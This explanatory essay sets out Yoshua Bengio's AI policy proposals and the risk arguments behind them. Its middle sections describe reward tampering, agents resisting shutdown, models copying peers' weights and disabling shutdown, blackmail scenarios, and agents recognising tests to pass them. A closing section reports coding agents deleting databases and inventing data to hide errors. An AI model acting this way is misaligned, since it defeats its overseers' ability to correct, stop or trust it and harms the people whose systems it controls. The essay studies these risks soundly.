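# Yoshua Bengio's policy proposals for frontier AI: liability, licensing and precaution against autonomous agents

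## Bengio's proposals and the ideas they rest on

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, and it is the basis of nearly all current AI systems. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has focused on the risks of AI and on what governments should require of the companies that build the most capable systems. His proposals include licences, compulsory insurance and a duty to prove a system safe before training it. He called AI that acts on its own the central threat in an AFP interview of September 2026, printed in The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

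Bengio came to these proposals late, after ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He had thought it was between a few decades and a century away. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades. He was surprised by how far familiar methods went, without any scientific breakthrough, once companies combined them with enough data and computing power. He and LeCun believed that the systems still lacked part of what reasoning requires, though he suspected that researchers were close to supplying it. He warned that if human-level AI came within five years, regulators and international bodies would most likely not have had enough time to prepare.

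Three years later, Bengio gave a more self-critical account in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers. He admitted that he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and said that he could no longer play them down after ChatGPT.

### Models, compute and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. The label applies to different models as the field advances. GPT-2 would have qualified in 2019, although it could not reliably count to ten, as Bengio (2023) reminded the Senate in December 2023 in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*.

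Such a model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly the network's units act on one another. The developer starts with random values and has the network predict the next fragment of a text. A program measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it can use the model or train it further for other purposes. A developer who publishes this file releases the model with open weights.

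Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For models of this kind engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the network processes. Each weight requires about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction, and about four more when the program calculates the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and later stages of training add to the total. This measure appeals to regulators because the developer can calculate it in advance, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. In December 2023 Bengio recommended using compute as a proxy for danger, arguing that the properties of an advanced system often stay unknown until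 it is built. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

Guessing text is the first stage of training, which developers call pretraining. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning. On problems with checkable answers, the model learns to write out intermediate steps before it replies. This produces something that "looks like reasoning", the ability he had found incomplete in 2023. On practical tasks, the model learns to use software tools or interact with people. In alignment training, the scores come from human raters or from AI systems that predict what those raters would approve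 of.

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal, with little human direction. It can be easy to turn a chatbot into an agent. A program gives the model a goal, the model replies with an action such as a web search or a command, and the program carries out the action and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio cited AutoGPT, an early program of this type, as evidence of how easily a question-answering system can become one that acts on the internet with no person checking each step. Developers have since begun to train models specifically for such work.

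When Bengio writes that an agent "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. He explains in the September 2026 post that he is making no claim about consciousness. He treats this pursuit of goals as the central hazard because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on.

### The four factors

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio described three routes to major harm. Someone may use an AI system as a weapon. A system may do unintended damage through a rare failure or a hidden bias. Or people may lose control of a system and no longer be able to correct, stop or replace it. He then grouped the conditions that must be met before an AI system can do great harm under four headings: access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions. He called these choke points because public policy can act on each.

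Access concerns who may use or alter a powerful system, and under what rules. It also covers the duties and incentives of those who have access. Bengio compared such systems to passenger jets, which very few people may fly. Selecting pilots for skill and trustworthiness makes accidents much rarer. He recognised that restricting access could leave power with a few large companies, and suggested that a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations should be obliged to serve the public good.

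Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or society intended. Bengio explained it to the senators by comparing it to a problem with contracts. No contract can list every circumstance, so a supplier can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Anyone who writes down a goal for an AI system faces the same problem. His examples from existing products were modest, such as a dialogue system that insults its user. He wanted a ban on powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe.

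Bengio used "raw intellectual power" to mean how well a system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and training data. As an illustration, he said that ChatGPT took in, within a few months, text that would take tens of thousands of people their whole lives to read. He suggested that governments monitor and possibly restrict these three inputs.

Scope of actions is how far a system's effects reach, given society's ability to limit the damage. An AI system that controls powerful weapons can do far more harm than one that controls a building's heating.

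Bengio followed the four factors with a list of twelve specific measures. He did not say which factor each belonged to, but they sort without much trouble, and so do most of his later proposals:

- Licences fall under access, as does the question of who may hold or publish a model's weights.
- Proof of safety before training and release is an answer to misalignment, and so is research into AI that has no goals of its own.
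- Registration of models above a compute threshold keeps watch on raw intellectual power.
- Limits on what agents may do on the internet or with other tools narrow the scope of actions.

Liability and insurance are harder to assign to a single factor. Bengio mentioned liability under access, as one of the incentives for developers to take care, but a developer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to address all four factors.

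It is hard to tell how strict Bengio wanted the rules to be, even on the day of his Senate hearing. He asked in his written testimony for more scrutiny than the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries face, but in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, a summary he posted that day, he asked only for restrictions like those in the same industries.

### Chronology

- 25 July 2023: Bengio testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, where he set out the four factors and called for licences, registration and limits on autonomous action.
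- October 2023: With Hinton and more than twenty other researchers he published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper on the dangers of advanced AI and on what companies and governments should do about them.
- 6 December 2023: In a statement to a Senate forum on AI, he asked that developers of potentially catastrophic systems demonstrate safety before full training and deployment.
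- April 2024: *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, which he wrote for the journal *Science* with Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposed legal limits on building highly capable agents that plan over long periods.
- February 2025: He and several co-authors presented Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates the probability that statements are true and pursues no goals in the world.
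- June 2025: He launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop that design.
- November 2025: He proposed compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers, on the model of nuclear power.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appeared, with Bengio as its chair.
- 23 September 2026: Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called for proof of safety, licensing, required liability insurance and the reporting of security incidents.
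- 24 November 2026: He called for a stop to building ever more capable systems, in the paraphrase of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

The two Senate texts, the Security Council speech and the open letter of October 2026 carry only Bengio's name, so they are the safest guide to what he himself wants. Cohen and Kolt, later his co-authors in *Science*, both commented on the two Senate texts. The October 2023 paper, the *Science* article and the Scientist AI paper are joint works, limited to what all the co-authors could accept. Each co-author may have wanted to ask for more or to emphasize different points.

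The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews evidence about what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the available safeguards work. According to Bengio's website, more than 100 independent experts contributed, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition came out in January 2025 and an interim update followed that October. The 2026 edition runs to 220 pages and, according to Transformer's launch interview *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, makes no specific policy recommendations, so it cannot be cited as an endorsement of licensing or insurance. In that interview, Bengio said that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest, but he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. Since 2026 he has also co-chaired a separate body, the Independent International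 Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to a United Nations briefing record.

### Where his emphasis moved

In the texts he wrote alone, Bengio repeats one demand with little change: developers of the most dangerous systems must show that a system is safe to get permission for it. In July 2023 he spoke of licences. That December he spoke of authorisations, which a government would grant only on scientific evidence, with the burden of proof on the developer, as it is for a new drug. In September 2026 he returned to licences and compared frontier AI to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

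Liability grew in prominence more than any of Bengio's other proposals. He mentioned it only in passing in July 2023 and not at all in the December statement, but by the time of the Security Council speech, compulsory insurance was one of his main requests, alongside licensing. The information he wanted disclosed also changed. At first he wanted developers to document their methods and safety analysis for auditors. In December 2023 he was more concerned that governments should know where the most advanced models and the hardware to train them are, as they do with uranium. By 2026 he wanted companies to report every security incident, under a definition that all countries share.

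Bengio has been less consistent in calling for a general slowdown. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In his Senate texts of the same year, he did not repeat that request. He asked instead for powers to stop particular systems, and for strict rules or bans on methods such as reinforcement learning in highly advanced AI until there is clear evidence of safety. He called for a general slowdown again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, described recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI, and a month later he wrote in an open letter that "[w]e need to slow down."

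The letter also differs from the earlier texts in being addressed to employees of the frontier companies. Bengio urged them to leave and told them that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. Meanwhile, his confidence in a technical solution had grown. In January 2026 he said that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). In October he said he was more confident than ever that AI could remain under human control, but wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people. The November call to stop building ever more capable systems may go further than the October letter, but the wording is the broadcaster's and does not make clear whether he meant a permanent halt or one that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe.

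## Why Bengio treats autonomous goal-pursuit as the central hazard

Bengio gave his reasons at greatest length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025), the paper that introduced Scientist AI. He and his colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent a system is, how consistently it works towards a goal, and how much it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be brilliant and still have no way to act. The danger they describe comes from a system that ranks high on all three measures and has a slightly wrong goal, even if it bears people no malice.

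### From a goal to a loss of control

An example illustrates the comparison with a contract that Bengio offered the senators. Suppose a city hires a company to repair its streets and pays it according to how few complaints are open at the end of each month. The company can fill potholes, or it can make the complaint form so long that most residents give up. It may do the latter even though it knows what the city wanted. An AI system can likewise understand the intention behind its goal and still pursue the literal wording, so greater intelligence alone does not solve the problem. The city can forbid long forms in the next contract, but by then the company has already used the loophole. Bengio and his co-authors call this problem goal misspecification. They doubt that anyone can solve it by adding clauses, because a goal without loopholes would have to rule out an exponentially large number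 of unacceptable acts.

Even a developer who wrote the perfect goal would still have to get the system to learn it. In one experiment that the paper describes, researchers trained an agent in a video game by rewarding it only for collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because doing so had earned just as much reward in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Tests before release can easily miss it, since the right goal and the wrong one produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

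Reinforcement learning brings a further problem, because the reward is a number that a program writes into computer memory, and a sufficiently capable agent could write it there itself. In the city example, the company would get the password to the complaints database and set the count to zero. Bengio and colleagues call this reward tampering and compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but, once it has grown into a grizzly, can take the fish from the trainer's hand. They argue that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the best policy for an agent that maximises long-term reward.

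They use no equations, but a small calculation shows how shutdown comes into it. Developers typically train such an agent to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the largest possible reward per step is 1. An agent that collects 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Honest work that earns an average of 0.6 per step is worth 60. Suppose also that the agent can overwrite its reward, and that with probability p its operators notice at once and switch it off. Shutdown matters to the agent only because the rewards stop, not because it fears death. Tampering is then worth (1 − p) × 100, which is more than 60 whenever p is below 0.4. A weak agent that would probably be caught does better by working honestly, and in tests it looks just like an agent with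 the right goal. An agent that can hide the change or disable the switch has a lower p, and once p falls below 0.4, tampering is the better plan.

Much the same holds for goals unrelated to reward. An agent told to finish a piece of software can't do so if someone switches it off, and it may make more progress with more money, more computing power or more copies of itself. Researchers call staying switched on and gaining such resources instrumental goals, because they serve whatever other goal the agent has. Similarly, the street company would lobby the council to keep its contract, however it planned to use the income.

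Greater capability makes each of these problems worse. Bengio and his co-authors appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their example, which they admit is apocryphal, is a nail factory that made tiny, useless nails to meet a quota by number, then huge, equally useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Working towards a measure serves the real aim up to a point, but beyond that point a stronger optimiser improves the measure at the expense of the aim. A more capable agent is also better at concealing what it has done.

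The comparison with a contract fails here, which supports Bengio's argument. A city can sue a contractor or refuse to pay. Bengio and his co-authors think bargains between people generally hold because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and they expect no such balance between people and AI systems far more capable than people.

Reward tampering is probably the weakest part of the argument. The calculation assumes an agent that pursues the number in memory for its own sake, but the agent in the video game had learned to run to the end of the level. If training often produces such accidental goals, an agent may have no reason to tamper with its reward. The conclusion does not depend on reward tampering, though, because a misspecified or misgeneralised goal would be enough. The paper also describes a route that involves no reward at all. Language models learn from writing in which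 people protect themselves and deceive one another, and a model that imitates those people may do the same.

### Would an agent really resist being switched off?

Philosophers have examined the step from goals to self-preservation more closely than the other steps. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) proved theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Suppose an agent expects to do better if it keeps running, and cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. If its preferences also meet some standard conditions, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the switch.

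Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but questions whether the indifference is realistic. His dog would prefer to eat what it finds on a walk, yet drops it when told to. An agent that gives some weight to human wishes may similarly prefer to keep running in general but to stop when somebody asks. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing would do damage. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals, and that a catastrophe for humanity would frustrate many of them. The usefulness of self-preservation therefore doesn't by itself imply that an agent will resist shutdown even when the result is catastrophic. That conclusion also requires a premise about how little weight the agent gives to people.

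Bengio and his co-authors give some support for that premise. They expect a safety goal to conflict with the agent's main task, and a capable agent to look for loopholes in the safety goal so that it can complete the task. But experiments are needed to establish how much weight real systems give to an instruction to stop.

### What the experiments found

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for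 GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs after being told that this instruction took priority over all others.

The dispute is about why the models resisted shutdown. A team at Google DeepMind repeated the set-up with three models and told them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The models stopped resisting completely, even when the team added that a more capable system would replace them. One reading is that the models had originally received two conflicting instructions and were trying to finish the mathematics. Thorstad also points out that the experiment used only one task, which was harmless, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. These are good reasons to reject talk of a survival instinct. They do less damage to Bengio's argument, since an agent that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task is doing what the argument from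 instrumental goals predicts. The DeepMind result does, however, challenge the idea that such behaviour is hard to correct.

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a larger test, *ShutdownMod*. It inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of AI agents working on programming tasks. The 63,000 tests covered seven current models and varied the wording and timing of the request. Agents could check a digital signature to verify whether the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two standard collections of tasks, and in 1.4% on sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the standard collections.

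These rates are low, but they depend heavily on the signature check. In earlier runs without it, Qwen's rate on the same collection was 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23%, compared with zero with the check. Some of that caution is useful, because an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false stop request in a data file, which the agents should have ignored, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. However, doubt about the sender does not explain every refusal. In the sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents gave the unfinished task as their reason, and one took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An agent's stated reason may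 not be the real cause of its behaviour, and the researchers counted agents that postponed, refused or went on working, which is much less extreme than disabling an off switch.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper by University of California researchers presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reported more drastic behaviour. The researchers told eight models about another AI model and their past dealings with it, but did not ask them to protect it. All eight protected it at least sometimes, for example by disabling shutdown processes or copying its weights, and the rate reached 99% in some conditions. The researchers suspect that the models may be reproducing patterns from human data, such as an aversion to harming others (Fortune, 2026). If so, this is better evidence for the danger of imitating people than for the danger of maximising reward.

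Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already objected to experiments like these. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what they saw. They criticised studies that lack control conditions and place models in elaborate stories. In one of these, a model discovers from invented emails that an employee is having an affair, and blackmails him. The experimenters had closed off the other ways of reaching the goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. They also observed that a model choosing between two desserts to recommend would waver in the same way as one choosing between finishing a task and shutting down, and nobody would call the dessert model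 a threat to humanity. They nevertheless think that scheming is possible in principle, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

*SchemeArena* (2026), which varies test conditions one at a time, provides the most direct evidence on goals. Giving a model an explicit long-term goal sharply raised the rate of scheming, to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested. This supports Bengio's focus on goal-pursuit. It also suggests that, in these models, much of the danger depends on what people write in the instructions, which is easier to control than a goal instilled unnoticed in training. The peer-preservation results suggest the opposite, and nobody has yet shown whether instructed or trained-in goals will matter more in stronger systems.

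### From an unknown probability to precaution

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that these arguments don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. They base the second half of their case on the precautionary principle, the rule that a grave but uncertain danger justifies protective action before its likelihood is known. They argue that losing control of AI could be as bad as human extinction and that its likelihood is very hard to establish, so society should assess the risk before taking it. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%, but these figures are opinions, not measured frequencies.

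They name two precedents, gain-of-function research and geoengineering. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study them. Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale interference with the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. Neither is a simple case of prohibition. The United States stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. Geoengineering is an awkward precedent because holding back from it leaves in place the warming it is meant to reduce.

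That awkwardness is the core of a well-known objection by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In its weak form, the precautionary principle holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a version limited to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to the weak form. The strong form requires regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high, and it often puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because regulation carries risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, so the strong form, taken seriously, forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

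Bengio's wording in 2025 is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle, since he and his co-authors ask society to "proceed with sufficient caution". His policies are closer to the strong form because they put the burden of proof on developers. Sunstein's objection that precaution can create its own risks therefore applies to him. Holding back capable agents could delay medical research or better defences against cyberattacks, and a country that holds back alone may let a less careful rival take the lead.

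Bengio still has a better answer than most people who invoke the strong form of the precautionary principle. His demand covers a limited class of systems, and the harm he fears cannot be undone, whereas a delayed drug can still reach later patients. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also weigh the losses caused by precaution. Bengio tries to reduce those losses by offering non-agentic AI as a substitute that could supply many of the same benefits. If the substitute works, giving up dangerous agents sacrifices fairly little. If it does not, he has to justify forgoing all their benefits, and the precautionary principle cannot provide that justification. The principle also does not solve the problem of rivals building such agents, for which the 2025 paper proposes global coordination.

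### Two opposing views

Yann LeCun rejects an early step in the argument for precaution. He thinks people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine will have them only if somebody builds them in. He considers today's language models hard to control, and proposes instead AI that plans its actions with a model of the world and chooses the plan that best meets its objective, subject to built-in guardrails it cannot violate. Engineers would refine these guardrails over many versions, as they did with jet engines, which nobody could have proved safe before building one.

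Bengio's 2025 paper considers adding prohibitions to an agent's goal, though it doesn't attribute the idea to LeCun. It argues that nobody knows how to write a program that separates right from wrong perfectly, and that a capable planner will find and exploit a small error. On learning from successive versions, Bengio told the Senate that people tend to fix loopholes only after somebody has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there may be only a few chances to get it right. LeCun and Bengio disagree mainly about how bad the early failures will be. LeCun's method works if people can contain and fix them, as they can with a bad engine on a test stand, but Bengio's argument depends on at least one early failure being irreversible.

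The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a different assumption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. They are less concerned with a system's capability than with the power people give it. They argue that an agent that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs, so no sensible firm would trust it with large ones. Firms can also monitor their agents, limit their permissions and build in fail-safes without having solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, in the sense that the true risk may be zero. They would prioritise resilience over restriction, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, which would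 help whatever AI turns out to be like. They argue that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate control of AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a clean record on small jobs would prove little, because an agent with a dangerous goal and enough understanding would behave well until it could succeed. They also doubt that firms and governments competing this hard will be patient. They think some attacks favour the attacker too strongly for resilience to be enough. For example, a new virus could spread for months or years while people test and manufacture a vaccine, even if friendly AI helped design it.

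The experiments do not settle this either. Most of the failures that Biyani and colleagues counted were visible, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared more than a year before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and critics can fairly ask whether firms limit permissions as carefully as the two assume. Bengio's strongest point is that deception would remove the warning signs that gradual adaptation relies on. This point is also the hardest to test, because an agent that deceives well enough leaves no evidence.

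### Harms that do not depend on agency

A reader who sides with LeCun, or with Narayanan and Kapoor, can still accept some of Bengio's proposals, because loss of control was only one of the dangers he described to the Senate. He warned that a model trained on molecular biology could help somebody design a medicine or a chemical weapon. He mentioned loan programs that discriminate against people of colour, and military staff who might trust a faulty recommendation during a nuclear alert. In these cases a person has the goal and uses the AI system as a tool. He also feared concentration of power, which would be a problem even if the most powerful systems did exactly as they were told.

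Limits on autonomous agents and public support for non-agentic AI depend most on the argument that agency is dangerous. The risk of misuse alone can justify licensing, or a decision on whether to publish a model's weights. Liability and insurance need even less justification, because courts already award damages for ordinary accidents. Removing agency would not remove the risk of misuse. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that somebody could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, and they want security measures and laws to prevent this.

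## Limits on building and deploying autonomous agents

In July 2023, Bengio asked the US Senate for "strict regulatory requirements or bans" on developing highly advanced AI by methods, such as reinforcement learning, that may give a system goals nobody intended. The restrictions would last until there was clear evidence of safety. He also wanted governments to limit how highly capable systems can act in the world, for instance through the internet or specialised tools.

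In one of Bengio's scenarios, an AI system orders DNA online from biotechnology companies and hires people to help assemble a deadly pathogen, who don't realise what they are doing. He proposed checks at some of the points where such a system would need outside help. Programs would screen requests to powerful AI systems for signs of terrorism or of an attempt to increase the system's own power. Anyone with an email or social media account would have to register in person with identification, so that an AI system could not quickly take over large numbers of accounts. This requirement would burden everybody who wants an email address, most of whom have nothing to do with advanced AI.

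The testimony does not define "highly advanced" or explain which uses of reinforcement learning are too risky. Bengio and four co-authors tried to be more specific the following April in *Science*.

### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* is about long-term planning agents, which it defines as algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when they expect A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. A program built to maximise a company's profits over ten years would qualify, but a chess program would not, because its goal ends with the game.

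Michael Cohen, the article's lead author, discussed it in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. He said the central example of a long-term planning agent in current research is a reinforcement learner trained to do well at long-term goals. He accepted that some of these agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but said nobody knows how to build only those.

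In an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, Cohen described the conditions under which he expects an agent to escape human control. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must allow that tampering with its reward might benefit it, and be able to experiment with its reward signal without losing much. It must also be capable of a successful takeover. After seizing its own reward, such an agent would still benefit from using more energy and resources to reduce the chance that somebody interrupts it, because that chance never falls quite to zero.

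### Why the authors distrust tests

"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" argues that regulators cannot rely on testing an autonomous agent after it is built if the agent is sufficiently capable. To find out whether it would escape if it could, testers have to give it an opportunity. The agent may take a real opportunity, and if it notices that the opportunity is fake, it has every reason to behave well until the test is over.

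Cohen expects more realistic simulations, such as a simulated internet in which an escape does no damage, to fail with the first agents that can recognize them as simulations. He expects the simulations to work until then, possibly for years and through hundreds of published papers, but those successes would provide no evidence about the agents that can tell the difference.

A dangerous agent's chance of passing safety tests undetected rises steeply as it gets better at recognising them. Suppose the agent misbehaves in every test except those it recognises. If it recognises half of them, and each test is independent of the others, its chance of getting through ten tests undetected is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell around half the time that it was being tested, according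 to Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When the testers told Astra that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less.

So tests probably still reveal a good deal about present systems, as the shutdown experiments did. But it is optimistic to assume that the tests are independent. The most important tests offer an agent a way to escape, and because these are also the hardest to make realistic, an agent might recognise exactly those.

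Developers have also hoped to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, in a chain that leads back to people. OpenAI's former superalignment team worked on this approach, known as scalable oversight. Cohen thinks it fails if the supervisors are reinforcement learners too. An agent that gained control of its own reward could also set its supervisors' rewards to the maximum, and they would only have to let it do so. He is much more hopeful about a chain of systems that imitate people, which he compares to a human organisation.

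### What the article would forbid

Testing a finished agent may be dangerous or useless, so Bengio and his co-authors want the law to apply before anyone builds one. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, quotes their core rule that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

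To put this into practice, Cohen said, regulators might first list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate what resources and kind of training could produce such an agent, and forbid anyone to train a long-term planner at or above that level. Training compute would be one crude measure. Cohen suggested a limit of 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, then said the exponent might be in the thirties, depending on the next few years. A government could extend the rule abroad by signing treaties and verifying compliance, or by denying other countries the hardware.

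The rule would exempt systems below the resource limit and systems that purely imitate people. Predicting exactly what a person will write next may require more than human understanding, but the resulting text is only about as effective as what the person would have written. Cohen admits that somebody could retrain an imitator for another objective, and that it could then use abilities it had not been using. The exemption is safe only if the law also covers retraining, which usually takes far less compute than the original training and is harder for a regulator to notice.

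Imitation also does not remove every danger, since people deceive others and protect themselves too. On the podcast, Cohen claimed only that a pure imitator would not direct its abilities towards radically superhuman activities.

Cohen acknowledged that the ban would stop some harmless systems, but he expected the number to fall as researchers learned which agents would take an opportunity to escape. For governments unwilling to impose the ban, he suggested export controls on hardware and more transparency about companies' safety tests.

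### Tracing agents already in use

By 2026, companies were giving AI agents access to their software and databases. In an interview that May, reported in The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026), Bengio called for records that trace what these agents have done and for clear accountability over who controls them. The article describes two failures. An agent from the programming company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the production database and backups of the software firm PocketOS. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant wiped a company's database despite being told to freeze all code changes, then invented data to cover up its errors.

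*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already described what such a trail might include: identifiers that show other parties they are dealing with an agent, monitoring that can flag an action as it happens, and logs that people can inspect afterwards. Noam Kolt, a co-author, also worked on the *Science* article. In a case like PocketOS, a log would help establish which command deleted the data and who had granted the access. Monitoring might have stopped the command if the monitor had flagged it as destructive in time.

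The Replit case suggests that an agent must not be able to edit its own log. Traceability also reduces privacy, because a complete record of an agent that handles someone's email is partly a record of that person's life. It is still the easiest of Bengio's limits on agents to defend, because even a company that regards loss of control as science fiction needs to know why its database disappeared.

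Logging does much less to reduce the danger that concerns Bengio most. A log helps people correct an agent after a mistake, so it is useful only while they can still correct the agent.

### From particular agents to the pace of development

Bengio later called for limits on more than long-term planners. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. That wording covers tools that terrorists could misuse as well as agents with their own goals.

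CBS News reported in November that he wanted companies to stop building ever more capable systems. Pravda.Ru's *Yoshua Bengio and LawZero Advocate for Regulating Compute to Slow AI Development*, a less reliable source, describes how he would enforce this. According to the article, which seems to retell the CBS interview, he sees regulating computing resources as the main way to slow development, and complains that too much hardware goes into training the next models and too little into using existing ones for society's benefit. This is at least consistent with his 2023 testimony.

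Rodriguez describes one such "speed limit", in which governments would cap the compute that a company may use to train a single model, and raise the cap slowly. Existing models would stay available, and businesses could keep finding uses for them. She also considers an alternative based on checkpoints. A company could continue until its model showed a dangerous capability, and would then have to prove that it can control the model before making it any stronger. Checkpoints would delay only the companies that have a problem to fix. But they depend on good safety tests, and a dangerous model would already exist when it reached a checkpoint, so thieves could steal it or it might try to escape. A speed limit avoids both problems by slowing all developers, including those whose models are harmless.

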